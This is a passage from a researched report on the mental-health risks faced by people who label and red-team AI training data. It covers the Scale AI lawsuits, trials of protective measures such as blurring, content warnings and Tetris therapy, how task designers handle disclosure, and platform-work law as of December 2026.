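The denial about child sexual abuse material may not contradict the plaintiffs, because that term usually refers to images and videos and the plaintiffs describe writing text. The two sides do disagree about warnings, support and what happened to people who asked for help. Job advertisements, warning screens and account records could settle much of this disagreement. Evidence of what Scale did when someone withdrew from a task would also help, since a right to withdraw protects workers little if the platform then stops offering them work.

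As of late 2026, there appears to be no published ruling on whether the plaintiffs' allegations are true and no announced settlement.

### A $12.5 million settlement over wages

A related case against Scale has gone further, but it is about pay. Steve McKinney, also a plaintiff in Schuster, filed it in a California state court in December 2024. He argued that Scale had misclassified its workers as independent contractors, which deprived them of protections such as the minimum wage, overtime pay and meal breaks. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove that the person is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work.

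King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers and was advertising for clients, reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* that Scale AI reached a $12.5 million settlement, which the court has preliminarily approved. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020, and February 28, 2026. Scale denies liability. The firm expects that thousands of workers had claims. If 10,000 people shared the fund equally, each would get $1,250 before legal costs.

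The parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether McKinney's account was true. The settlement doesn't show that the work made anyone ill. Some of the allegations are still useful background because they describe conditions that could make harmful content harder to cope with. McKinney alleged that software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and that Scale docked their pay when a task ran over its time estimate. Under such a rule, a worker who took five minutes to recover from an upsetting item could lose pay.

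According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024), McKinney also alleged in the complaint that workers didn't get enough time to draft answers to questions about self-harm and violence. If that is true, the time limits could also have affected people who used the finished model.

Other cases are also about employment terms. Clarkson Law Firm filed a similar class action against Surge AI, another data company, in May 2025. The same month, former Scale worker Chloe Agape sued Scale over wages on the day the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into the company, according to Gazetteer SF. That investigation therefore produced no official findings against Scale, but this doesn't clear the company, because an agency can drop an investigation for many reasons.

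Privacy is also in dispute. In October 2026 the European group noyb brought five complaints over Outlier, alleging tracking by third parties, identity checks that workers had to go through again and again, and a failure to answer people who asked for their personal data, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Scale says it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them.

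### Better evidence of conditions than of illness

Establishing how an employer behaved takes far fewer witnesses than establishing how many workers became ill. One genuine payslip can prove a rate of pay, and a contract can prove that OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour. If several workers independently remember the same quota, it probably existed. But four distressed people out of about 36 can't show whether the rest were distressed, and the six plaintiffs in Schuster are even weaker evidence about the thousands of people who have worked for Scale.

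The accounts are also stronger evidence of missing warnings than of diagnoses. Workers for GlobalLogic and Scale told their stories through different channels, but both groups describe learning about the disturbing content only after they had taken the job. Company surveys are unlikely to reveal this, because they tend to come from projects, such as Anthropic's, where the researchers themselves wrote the warning.

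The workers in these accounts are not a random sample. Journalists look for people with a story, lawyers choose plaintiffs with strong claims, and unions hear most from people who want conditions to change. Secrecy agreements also affect who speaks. Workers who found the job dull but harmless have little reason to break one. Badly hurt workers have a strong reason to speak, but they may also be the most afraid of losing their income. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the published accounts could make harm look either more or less common than it is.

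Few of these accounts explain who made a diagnosis or how. Even a proper questionnaire can greatly overstate the rate of PTSD, as it did in the study by Gauthier and colleagues, and a worker's own statement that they have PTSD is even less certain. But someone who earns $2 an hour or has no health insurance may never see a clinician, so the lack of a diagnosis isn't evidence of good health.

The hardest problem is telling whether workers' distress comes from the content they see or from their working conditions. In the union's survey, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, which could cause anxiety and poor sleep even in people who label only harmless images, such as traffic lights. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Outlier worker in India who compared pairs of answers from AI models for about five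 hours a day over three days. The worker earned roughly $20 to $30, but then received an email saying that the account was suspended for breaking the rules, and was paid nothing. There is no sign that this worker saw anything disturbing. Outlier didn't answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions.

Companies that run both kinds of project could separate these causes fairly easily. They could compare workers who label disturbing text with workers on the same pay and contract who label harmless text, asking everyone the same questions before and after the work. None of the lawsuits or investigations has such a comparison group.

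### Workers who want to keep the work

Some workers who describe harm also want the job. One worker told Perrigo that when Sama's managers said they didn't want to expose the OpenAI team to such content again, the staff replied that the work was how they provided for their families. Most of them moved to lower-paid projects without the explicit-content bonus, and others lost their jobs. The hierarchy of controls ranks removing a hazard above every other measure, but in this case removing it also reduced or ended workers' pay.

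Mophat Okinyi's contribution to the Data Workers' Inquiry describes how workers in African countries lost their work in March 2024, when Remotasks, another Scale platform, shut down thousands of their accounts. The union's American study also found that workers value the flexibility and accessibility of data work, despite their complaints about pay.

Workers like these are a good reason to doubt that a few plaintiffs and interviewees represent everyone, especially as most tasks on such platforms probably involve nothing disturbing. But we would learn very little from the average opinion of all data workers about the small group who write prompts about child abuse.

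## Trials of ways to reduce psychological harm

Workers who depend on the income need safeguards that make the job less harmful without taking it away. Employers already offer several, such as warnings, blurred images and counselling. Researchers have tested some in controlled trials, but mostly on crowdworkers, students or hospital staff, and hardly ever on people who train AI systems. Safeguards also must not make the labels less accurate, and one that slows the work can expose workers to harmful material for longer.

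### Giving the labeling and the attacks to AI

The surest protection is for nobody to read the material. Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in December 2022, was an early large attempt to do without human readers. A chatbot answers provocative prompts, criticises its own answers against a short list of written principles, and rewrites them. Developers train it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human judgments about harm in training a preference model, although people in the original project still compared answers for helpfulness.

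AI judges have since become routine in training. Developers also automate red-teaming by having one model write attacks, a second respond to them and a third score the responses.

Constitutional AI still exposed people to harmful content at the start, because human red-teamers had written many of its prompts. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) point out in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* that software can't learn to recognise harmful content until people have labelled some. For example, the labellers on OpenAI's project in Kenya were building an automatic filter.

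Pendse and colleagues expect that automation might make the remaining human work harsher, because people would be left to produce the kinds of content that automated attacks miss. This is a conjecture, and no published study seems to have compared workers' exposure or health before and after automation.

The effect on each labeler would depend on staffing. Suppose ten labelers share 1,000 items, 100 of them severe, so each person sees ten severe items. Software then takes over 800 items but recognises only 20 of the severe ones, leaving 200 items, of which 80 are severe. If all ten labelers stay, each sees eight severe items. If the employer keeps only two, each labels 100 items as before, but 40 of them are severe. Total exposure has fallen by a fifth and eight people no longer see any severe items, but the other two see four times as many.

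AI labeling is much faster than human labeling, but its accuracy is harder to judge because people disagree about what counts as harmful. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Gordon and colleagues of an older toxicity classifier. The classifier scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.73 once the researchers allowed for people's inconsistency. Today's models are far more capable, but human disagreement still complicates any comparison with human labels.

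### Softening abusive text

When a person has to judge the material, software can show them a milder version. Park and colleagues tested this for hate speech with 80 people, most of them young adults who had never worked as moderators. Each person moderated 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. The first group saw the comments unchanged. For the second group, a grey cover hid the target of the insult, such as "women". For the third, a language model reworded the offensive parts. The fourth group had both changes and could click to see the original words.

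| Version | Change in mood (scale from −24 to 24) | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −10.05 | 18.1 min | 79% |
| Target hidden | −7.95 | 18.1 min | 75% |
| Offensive parts reworded | −10.15 | 26.1 min | 80% |
| Both, with originals on click | −10.65 | 25.2 min | 79% |

Everyone's mood fell sharply, and the softened versions made no statistically significant difference to mood, fatigue or accuracy. Yet people who saw the softened versions rated the comments as less hateful, and 75% agreed that the rewording had protected them, so people's opinion of a safeguard is weak evidence that it works.

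One plausible explanation is that rewording made each comment milder but kept people reading about 44% longer. Participants also said they tried to work out the original insult, which takes effort and may bring the insult to mind anyway. But with only 20 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large benefit, of about 0.9 standard deviations. An 18-minute session is also much shorter than a shift.

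Softened text causes another difficulty for AI training, because a label given to the mild version would normally be attached to the original. Hiding the target of a comment could conceal a slur that was the only reason to remove it. Some participants who couldn't see the originals later wanted to delete comments they had kept. Labelers would need the option to see the original, and half of the interviewed participants who had that option said they used it often.

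### Grey and blurred images

Removing colour makes blood less vivid while leaving shapes visible. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested grey and blurred images with Google's own moderators on real review queues. The moderators reported their mood after a period with unaltered images and after a period with grey or blurred ones. Grey images improved positive mood, and moderators still caught the most violent and extreme content. Blurring irritated them and made their mood worse, even though they could see the original by moving the mouse over it.

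This study has the strength of taking place in a real workplace, but the moderators all knew that the display had changed, and they all saw the unaltered images first. Some may have reported feeling better because they expected grey images to help. Later experimenters randomly assigned about 300 people to grey, blurred or unaltered images and found no difference in mood, anxiety or intrusive memories. Greyscale is cheap, but the case for it now looks weak.

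Das and colleagues tested whether blurring works better when people control it. Crowdworkers sorted nine images as sexual, violent or safe, with three images of each kind. Different workers used each of six displays:

- no blur
- a medium blur that they couldn't remove
- a strong blur that they couldn't remove
- a strong blur with a slider to reduce it
- a strong blur that a click removed permanently from a small area
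- a strong blur that disappeared from a small area while the mouse hovered over it

Compared with unblurred images, the medium fixed blur reduced accuracy by 11.5 percentage points and the strong one by 26.9. With the hover version, accuracy was within half a point of the unblurred level. None of the versions significantly changed how long the task took.

Some of the blurring designs helped workers, but only on some measures. About 40% of those who saw unblurred images agreed that the work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 18% in the hover group and 51% in the click group. Average exhaustion was significantly lower with hover than without blur, and positive mood was significantly higher with the slider. No version clearly improved comfort or negative mood. Repeated clicking seems to have cancelled any protection the click design gave.

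These exhaustion scores are also predictions, since participants had just sorted nine images and were guessing how they would feel after doing it for a living. The experiment is good evidence that labelers can work accurately while seeing less of an image, but only modest evidence that this protects their well-being.

A different treatment may work for video. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that cartoonization, which makes footage look drawn, significantly reduced moderators' negative emotions. It removes realistic detail but keeps the action visible. It would be less useful for someone testing a video generator, who may have to judge how realistic the output is.

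### Warnings and consent

A content warning could help in two ways. A person might prepare emotionally and be less upset, or might decide not to look. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined 12 studies to test both possibilities. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, the results were:

- **Anticipation:** in five studies, people who received a warning were more anxious before the material appeared.
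- **Distress:** in nine studies, warnings made no difference to how upset people were afterwards.
- **Avoidance:** in five studies, people looked at the material about as often with a warning as without one.
- **Comprehension:** in three studies, warnings didn't change how well people understood a text.

The researchers suggest that warnings fail to prepare people because they describe a reaction without explaining how to reduce it. Some readers may also find forbidden material more tempting.

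*Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful at Reducing Negative Affect* (2019) reports that warnings also barely change intrusive thoughts. The results were similar for people with a history of trauma, which matters because some labelers and red-teamers will have such a history.

This evidence is unusually consistent, but it comes from a different situation. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* notes that most studies in the meta-analysis consisted of a single session and measured reactions immediately. Most also tested people in Western countries. Researchers haven't shown what happens when someone sees a warning before every item for months. If each warning causes a little anxiety and brings no relief, a banner on every item could make a shift slightly worse.

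There is still a case for risk disclosure, even if warnings don't make the material less distressing. A labeler who learns before signing a contract that the job includes descriptions of child abuse can turn it down. The avoidance studies measured whether people already taking part in an experiment would skip a text or image, which is a much smaller choice than whether to accept months of work.

Consent depends more on when workers are warned and what alternatives they have than on how the warning is worded. The Google raters who learned about violent material only after starting the job had already given up other options. An on-screen warning is of little use to someone who loses pay by skipping the item. Anyone deciding whether to warn workers should therefore judge a warning by whether people can act on it, and use other measures to reduce distress.

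### Breaks, mixed work and regular meetings

Employers can also change what moderators see during breaks from harmful material. *Awe versus aww* tested whether pictures of baby animals or impressive landscapes would help. More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented social media posts. The pictures did little, apparently because negative emotion built up faster than they could offset it. People who had worked in moderation longer had a stronger negative experience.

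The video experiments gave a better result. Pleasant clips shown between the disturbing ones significantly reduced negative emotions. One study used text and still pictures with experienced moderators, while Park and colleagues describe the other as a task of labeling videos of car accidents. Because the studies differed in several ways, it is too early to conclude that videos work and pictures don't. Neither result shows how people felt weeks later.

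*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) followed a small group of American labelers through a real AI project. The labelers worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks, rating online comments for qualities such as compassion and moral outrage. A researcher met with them every week to discuss difficult examples. As the labelers grew more confident about the definitions, the meetings became mainly mental health check-ins.

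Toxic comments reduced the time people were willing to work, and mixing in kinder comments eased the strain. One labeler still found the work demoralising at times and dreaded the weekly meeting. The study had no comparison group for well-being, so it can't show whether the meetings or the mix of comments prevented any harm.

It does provide evidence about accuracy. Agreement between labelers averaged about 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.27 in an earlier project that used isolated crowdworkers. The two projects had different labelers and comments, so the meetings may not explain the whole difference. Still, an employer who won't pay for weekly meetings to protect workers might pay for them to get better data. The meetings mainly require a skilled person's time over several weeks.

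### Tetris and other visual tasks

Some workers will develop intrusive memories despite every precaution. One of the AI text labelers in Kenya kept seeing a scene he had only read about. The most promising treatment for this symptom involves the puzzle game Tetris.

The person first briefly recalls the worst visual moment of the memory, without having to describe it. They then play for about 20 minutes while imagining how the falling blocks will look when turned. According to the theory in *A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma*, an intrusive memory is largely an image, and rotating shapes in the mind uses the same limited capacity for visual imagery. The competition for this capacity is meant to weaken the image so that it returns less often, but the person still remembers what happened.

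The early evidence came from laboratory studies in which volunteers experienced an artificial trauma, typically a distressing film. Those who did a demanding visual task during the film or soon afterwards had fewer intrusive memories. *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task* cautions that verbal tasks gave inconsistent results and sometimes led to more intrusive memories. It also explains that just playing Tetris isn't expected to work, so an employer who only supplied the game would not be providing this treatment.

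Researchers then studied real trauma. Medicom's *Treating intrusive memories after trauma in healthcare workers using Tetris* describes a small hospital study that had promising results with patients within six hours of a road accident. Labelers are more like the people in the next trials, who had been repeatedly exposed to trauma at work.

*Reducing intrusive memories after trauma via an imagery-competing task intervention* reports on 86 intensive care staff in Britain during the COVID-19 pandemic. All had at least three intrusive memories in the week before they joined. Half received the treatment immediately and half waited. In the fourth week, the median number of intrusive memories was one in the treated group and ten in the waiting group. People who know they are waiting may expect not to improve, so expectations could explain part of this difference.

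*A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories* (Beckenstrom and colleagues, 2026) dealt with that problem in a second trial. It compared the treatment with listening to music and with usual care, and neither the Tetris group nor the music group knew which was the real treatment. Both of these groups had one guided session and could then continue alone.

UKRI's *Tetris gameplay reduces traumatic flashbacks for health workers* reports 99 participants, about 40 of whom would have been assigned to Tetris. Euronews' *Playing Tetris reduces intrusive trauma memories, research finds* (2026) reports that after four weeks, the Tetris group's intrusive memories had fallen from 14 a week to one, a tenth of the number in the other groups. Six months after the trial, 70% of the Tetris group had none.

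Both trials were well designed and found large effects, but neither included AI workers. The treatment probably suits a labeler who keeps seeing a particular image in their mind. It is less suited to someone exhausted by quotas, or to a red-teamer ashamed of what they wrote, because neither problem is an unwanted mental image. In the AURA survey, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, so most content workers would not have qualified for these trials.

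The treatment also doesn't reduce people's exposure to what distresses them. An AI company can choose how much abuse its labelers read, whereas intensive care staff can't avoid seeing people die. A session takes little time away from work, but the trials didn't measure labeling accuracy because they didn't involve labelers. The University of Cambridge says the researchers now want to test larger and more varied groups, and a version without a guide. A platform with thousands of remote workers would probably need the unguided version.

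### Resilience training and counselling

Resilience training teaches people to notice stress and manage their reactions before they become ill. Pendse and colleagues recommend building it into the working day and point to a programme for content moderators by Steiger and colleagues, which aims in part to balance emotional distance at work with normal feelings outside it. This aim is sensible, because a moderator who becomes numb at home has still been harmed. But there seems to be no controlled trial of such training for labelers or red-teamers, so there is no good estimate of its effect on their health or accuracy.

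Trauma-focused therapy is an established treatment for PTSD, and a labeler with the disorder should be able to get it. It is uncertain, however, whether the counselling that employers typically provide prevents illness or relieves everyday distress. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey by Spence and colleagues in which moderators who had access to mental health services were less distressed, as were those who talked to coworkers. Moderators who used the services were not significantly less distressed.

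This doesn't show that counselling fails, because distressed people are more likely to seek it. Suppose people who see a counsellor start at 60 on a distress scale and drop to 50, while those who never go were at 50 all along. A survey taken afterwards would find no difference between the two groups, even though counselling had helped everyone who used it. Only a trial, or at least measurements before and after counselling, could show whether it works.

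In interviews, some moderators said they avoided counselling because they feared that counsellors would report them to their employer, worried about traumatising the counsellor, or wanted to leave work at work. Pendse and colleagues propose a clear separation between the counsellor and the company, paid support from former moderators, and written exercises that don't require anyone to describe what they saw. These measures would remove obstacles to getting help, but nobody has yet tested them on red-teamers.

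### Practices from other professions

Pendse and colleagues also looked for methods in professions that involve similar strains. Actors use "de-roling" to separate themselves from a character after a performance. An actor might think of the character as another person, or move to a different room. For a red-teamer working from home, Pendse and colleagues suggest a separate username, computer profile or chat program for attacks. Closing it would mark the end of the role.

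All of these ideas are proposals for red-teamers, and only a few have even indirect support from tests or surveys of other content workers.

| Profession | Proposed practice for red-teamers | Related evidence from content workers |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Leave the role deliberately, then discuss with others how it felt | None for leaving a role |
| Therapists | Vary the projects, and see the work as part of a larger effort to keep people safe | Labelers in one small project found mixed content easier |
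| Conflict photographers | Treat exposure like a dose of radiation, write down personal warning signs, and use a ritual before and after, such as imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen | More frequent exposure went with more distress in some surveys; the rituals are untested |
| Content moderators | Shrink images, mute sound, look at reminders of good uses of AI, and get support from peers | Pleasant pictures did little in one experiment; supportive colleagues went with lower distress |

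The most concrete idea is the photographers' list of warning signs. Each person writes down how stress usually changes their behaviour, emotions, beliefs about the work and physical state. One photographer might start drinking more and missing deadlines, while another might feel sick. They use the list to judge when to reduce their exposure. This would probably help only if the employer let them do so. A red-teamer on a strict quota might learn to recognise a problem but be unable to act on it.

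De-roling would be easy to test. A researcher could repeat the 45-minute session that Kim and colleagues used, randomly assign people to ten minutes of de-roling or ordinary rest afterwards, and then measure their distress again. About 55 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a benefit over rest equal to half the increase in distress that Kim and colleagues found. Ratings a few days later would show whether any benefit lasted. De-roling takes little time and could plausibly help, but its effects will remain unknown until someone runs this trial.

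### Ranking the safeguards

The table runs from the strongest evidence of a benefit to the weakest. Warnings come last because there is fairly strong evidence that they don't reduce distress.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it reduces distress or symptoms | Effect on accuracy and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a memory, then playing Tetris | Strong for intrusive memories, from randomised trials with health workers | Not measured |
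| Blurring that the viewer controls | Moderate to weak, from one short experiment with crowdworkers | Little change with hover or slider |
| Cartoon effects or pleasant clips for video work | Weak but positive, from short experiments | Not established for AI labeling |
| Counselling and support from colleagues | Mostly associations in surveys of moderators; therapy for diagnosed PTSD has much better support | Not measured |
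| AI labeling and automated red-teaming | Certain to remove exposure from people who stop doing the work; unknown for those who remain | Much faster; accuracy depends on the task |
| Greyscale | Conflicting | Little apparent loss |
| Mixed content and weekly meetings | Labelers' own reports, with no comparison group | Better agreement, but more staff time |
| Resilience training and de-roling | No controlled trial with AI workers | Unknown |
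| Softened text | No benefit in one small experiment | Similar accuracy; rewording took about 40% longer |
| Content warnings | Good evidence of no benefit, though they may still support consent | Little effect on comprehension |

This order is almost the reverse of the hierarchy of controls. A researcher can randomly assign a 20-minute game far more easily than a company's staffing, so the safeguards at the bottom of the hierarchy have had better trials. An employer who relied only on the trials would treat intrusive memories well but wouldn't try to prevent them. Employers need less proof to justify reducing the amount of severe material each person sees, provided they don't pass the same material to fewer people.

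## What companies, task designers and laws do in practice

On crowdsourcing platforms, where companies and researchers post small paid tasks, the task designer usually decides whether to use a safeguard. The designer also chooses the material, writes the instructions and sets the pay. For *Locating Risk*, researchers interviewed 23 designers of tasks with sensitive content, 16 from industry and seven from universities. Most had posted labeling tasks, and nine had asked workers to write prompts that would provoke a model.

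### How a task ends up without a warning

The study divides a designer's work into three stages. During conceptualization, the designer decides the task's purpose and what material it needs. Designers often begin deciding whether to warn workers at this stage, by guessing what workers can tolerate. One designer assumed that most crowdworkers had seen so much online that nothing would surprise them. Another reviewed examples with colleagues and agreed on a limit for each kind of content. A third considered whether the share of negative material was high enough to justify a warning. A designer who decides at this stage that the material is ordinary has little reason to think about a warning later.

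When specifying a task, the designer writes the title, description, instructions and consent form. Some designers believed that an accurate description was warning enough. One listed "toxicity" and "minority groups" as keywords because Amazon's Mechanical Turk had a field for them. Others mentioned possibly sensitive material without saying what it was, and a few named the content and the reactions it might cause, such as fear and depression.

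An accurate task description can still mislead workers. *Locating Risk* opens with an invented but realistic task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations", in which the conversations are messages to a suicide hotline. A worker could easily accept the task without expecting to read about self-harm.

Task designers also decide how workers can leave. One asked workers before the task whether they wanted to continue, and let them withdraw without penalty. Another asked again partway through. A third told workers that quitting wouldn't count against them, but that they would lose their pay, which is effectively a penalty. If a half-hour task pays $6, someone who stops after 20 minutes loses $4 for work already done.

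Evaluation is designers' last chance to find out that a warning was missing. Some looked for short answers or abandoned tasks, although a short answer could equally mean boredom or a confusing question. Others asked workers directly, and one learned that a worker blamed the task for giving him PTSD. Another designer had stopped asking, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints.

Even designers who want feedback may miss the people they most need to hear from. One platform showed its feedback form only at the end of a task, so anyone who left early in distress never saw it. One designer avoided this kind of problem by adapting a survey tool to show a form when someone tried to leave.

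Few designers described anyone checking their decisions. At one company, a quality assurance department reviewed every task before release. Another had written guidelines that designers should inform workers, but an employee said there would be no consequences if they didn't. All the university designers said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

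Ordinary practice could be worse than these designers reported, because designers who care about workers may have been more willing to give an interview, and people tend to describe their own conduct generously. Most of the designers worked in universities, research groups or small organisations, so the interviews are also weak evidence about large commercial labeling operations.

### Why designers fear that warnings spoil the data

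Many designers worried that warning workers about the risk would make the data worse by changing how people answer or who answers. Someone who has just read that a task contains hate speech may be quicker to see hatred in an ambiguous joke, an effect psychologists call priming. The people most affected by the material may also decline the task once warned.

These fears led some designers to reveal very little. One told workers that a study of sensitive topics was a survey of opinions about a computer system. Another chose not to filter for workers who had agreed to see sensitive content, because the study needed people who would react to it, though those people may also be the most likely to suffer.

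The second effect could be real. Suppose 20 of 100 labelers have been targets of a certain kind of abuse and mark 80% of borderline comments as hateful, while the other 80 mark 40%. If a warning leads half of the 20 to decline the work, the overall share marked hateful falls from 48% to about 44%, and a model trained on the labels learns to classify slightly fewer such comments as hateful.

But leaving out the warning doesn't necessarily close this gap in the data. If the same ten people open the task, become upset and quit, their answers are still missing, and they have had a bad experience. With a warning, the designer can at least count those who decline and recruit others with similar backgrounds.

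Priming is easier to limit, because a designer can describe the material without suggesting an answer. For example, the designer can write "Some of these comments contain racist insults" but leave out "Most people find these comments racist," which would suggest a label. Researchers studying completely spontaneous reactions may still need to withhold more information and explain the study afterwards, but ordinary labeling for AI training rarely depends on surprising workers.

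Other designers thought warnings improved the data. One designer had noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly. Workers also share information about good and bad employers on sites such as Reddit, and designers with a good reputation can attract attentive workers faster.

None of these designers described a controlled comparison, and *Locating Risk* found little research showing that disclosure harms data quality. It calls the choice between disclosure and data quality a false one. That may be too strong, given the selection effect, but designers are treating an untested harm as a known one. In experiments, trigger warnings rarely put people off, which gives a little more reason to doubt this harm, although the participants were not choosing paid work.

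Time pressure probably matters too. Two designers said that extra screening or disclosure could shrink the pool of workers and delay a project. A designer can easily mistake such a delay for a loss of quality.

### Where workers, designers and platforms disagree

For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues asked 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives to help design better warnings. Each person had a separate session of about an hour, partly so that workers could speak freely about the people who pay them. Participants first described their ideal system, then criticised mock-ups that varied in how detailed the warning was and how much control workers and designers had.

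Workers generally wanted detail. One wanted to know what the images in a task would show before deciding whether to take it. Several designers feared that such detail would drive people away. A platform representative suggested giving odds, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of content, hoping that precise numbers would reassure more people than they put off.

The groups also disagreed about what "sensitive" meant. One designer took it to mean private information about workers, while another took it to mean anything that might upset someone who had experienced it. A third rarely read the platform's definition because it seemed obvious. One task upset a worker, though its designer apparently saw nothing sensitive in it. A more detailed form won't help if the designer filling it in doesn't recognise that the task is sensitive.

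Filters caused a similar conflict. In one mock-up, the platform asked new workers whether they were willing to see sensitive content, but added that it couldn't guarantee to keep such content away from them. A worker replied that anyone who says no shouldn't see such tasks again. A platform representative acknowledged that the question "gives the company or the employer some cover". Another said that filtering by topic would require a large set of accurately labelled tasks, which is difficult to build and maintain.

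Not all workers wanted strong filters, because filtering out tasks reduces their income. Some preferred to read each warning and decide whether to take the task, while others wanted to block particular topics. One designer expected most workers to turn on a general filter, leaving too few for the study. Blocking by topic looks like the better compromise, since a person who can't bear violence may be willing to label insults.

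Designers wanted to control their own wording. Many were open to software suggestions if they could edit them, but one disliked the idea of being "scanned or judged". Workers were more interested in what happens when a warning fails. One worker thought designers should be held responsible for the harm and platforms should enforce the consequences.

Partial payment was the most promising area of agreement. A worker who found part of a task too distressing said there was "no option than to complete it". Several workers wanted to be paid for whatever they had finished, and one designer said that unfinished work would still be useful and that partial pay was reasonable.

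People disagreed more about higher pay. One worker reported earning $12.50 an hour, and several suggested $30 to $50 for this kind of work. A designer proposed that platforms charge 2% to 5% more for such work. Even if the worker received all of that, it would add at most about 63 cents an hour to the $12.50. Others worried that a large premium would tempt people into tasks that would hurt them. One suggested not advertising the extra pay, but that would deprive workers of information they need to decide whether to take the task.

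Another idea, from a platform representative, was to let people choose between one harmful question and five harmless ones for the same pay. If every question takes the same time, someone who always avoids the harmful ones would have to work five times as long for the same money.

Qian and colleagues interviewed only three representatives from two platforms, so their views can't represent the whole industry. The researchers also say they gave priority to workers' descriptions of harm when accounts conflicted. This is reasonable for a study of worker protection, but the paper is therefore not a neutral assessment of whose fears are correct.

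### What companies promise and what workers get

Company statements and research papers describe many of the same protections, but they are not equally good evidence that workers receive them.

| Project or platform | Stated protections | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-teaming, published 2022 | Content warning, free choice of topic, advice on breaks | Researchers' own account; most attackers earned money by the set, not the hour |
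| DeepMind labeling, published 2021 | Pay for time, a cap on the share of toxic text, a right to decline | Researchers report that some labelers did decline |
| OpenAI's text project at Sama, 2021–2022 | One-to-one counselling, a limit on exposure, opt-out without penalty | Workers described rare counselling and high quotas, and would have lost a bonus by moving to milder work |
| Scale AI's Outlier platform, 2025 statement | Advance warning, withdrawal at any time, wellness resources | Workers dispute this in a lawsuit, with no published ruling on the facts |
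| Prolific | A prompt for designers to flag sensitive content, filters, and a way for workers to report tasks | Some designers choose not to use the filters |
| Mechanical Turk | An optional adult-content requirement for workers aged 18 or over | One designer found warnings harder to add than on Prolific |

The two research projects are several years old, and both companies may have changed their practices since. The managers of both projects were also willing to publish the details. According to *Locating Risk*, several commercial services, including DataAnnotation, Remotasks and Surge AI, provide only limited public descriptions of their disclosure practices.

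DeepMind's account gives the best evidence of a working opt-out, because people used it. A company could run a stronger test by checking its own records to see whether those who declined received fewer offers the next month.

Workers need limits on both hours and content, or a single limit on the number of severe items they see. DeepMind's cap kept the worst text below a certain share of the total, but a labeler who worked twice as long would still have seen twice as much of it. If only hours are limited, the employer could raise the quota, and workers would see more severe items per hour.

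Access to counselling often depends on a person's contract. One AURA interviewee understood that well-being sessions were not for outside contractors. A platform representative told Qian and colleagues that the platform had provided mental health professionals for a red-teaming project. One of the interviewed workers said that a designer who lists another organisation's helpline is only making a show of virtue, since that organisation didn't assign the task.

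Care is even harder to provide after a contract ends, because symptoms can appear or continue when the worker no longer has access to the company's services. A crowdworker may work for a task designer for only half an hour. The opinion essay *Who Sees the Dark for AI?* proposes that model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's data and limits, should also record how long people saw dangerous material, whether they could refuse, and what care was available afterwards. This would make developers' promises easier to compare, but someone independent would still need to check the reports because developers would be writing about themselves.

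### Legal duties in December 2026

General workplace safety law already applies to many feedback providers. In the United States, employers must keep jobs free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This clearly covers an employee who teaches a dangerous robot, but it is harder to apply to someone distressed by text. European Union law is broader and requires employers to protect workers' health in every aspect of the job. British employers also owe some duties to non-employees whose safety their business affects. Most of these protections are strongest for employees.

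The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses employment status. If a platform controls someone's work, the law will presume that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss someone, which would help a labeler whose account suddenly stops working.

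Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft. The EU's highest court can fine a country for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

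Haász also reports that the directive bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. The ban protects workers from intrusive monitoring, but a platform that used software to detect distress from labelers' typing, in order to protect them, might also break the rule. Platforms can avoid this problem by asking labelers to choose their own limits or by letting them stop.

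The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted a treaty on platform work on June 12, 2026. The treaty covers online work such as data labelling and content moderation, as well as deliveries and taxi rides. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against the treaty, and the United Kingdom abstained.

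The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments to take measures to prevent accidents, illness and other injuries to platform workers' health, whether or not those workers are employees. Governments must also ensure that workers can leave a situation they reasonably believe presents "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health".

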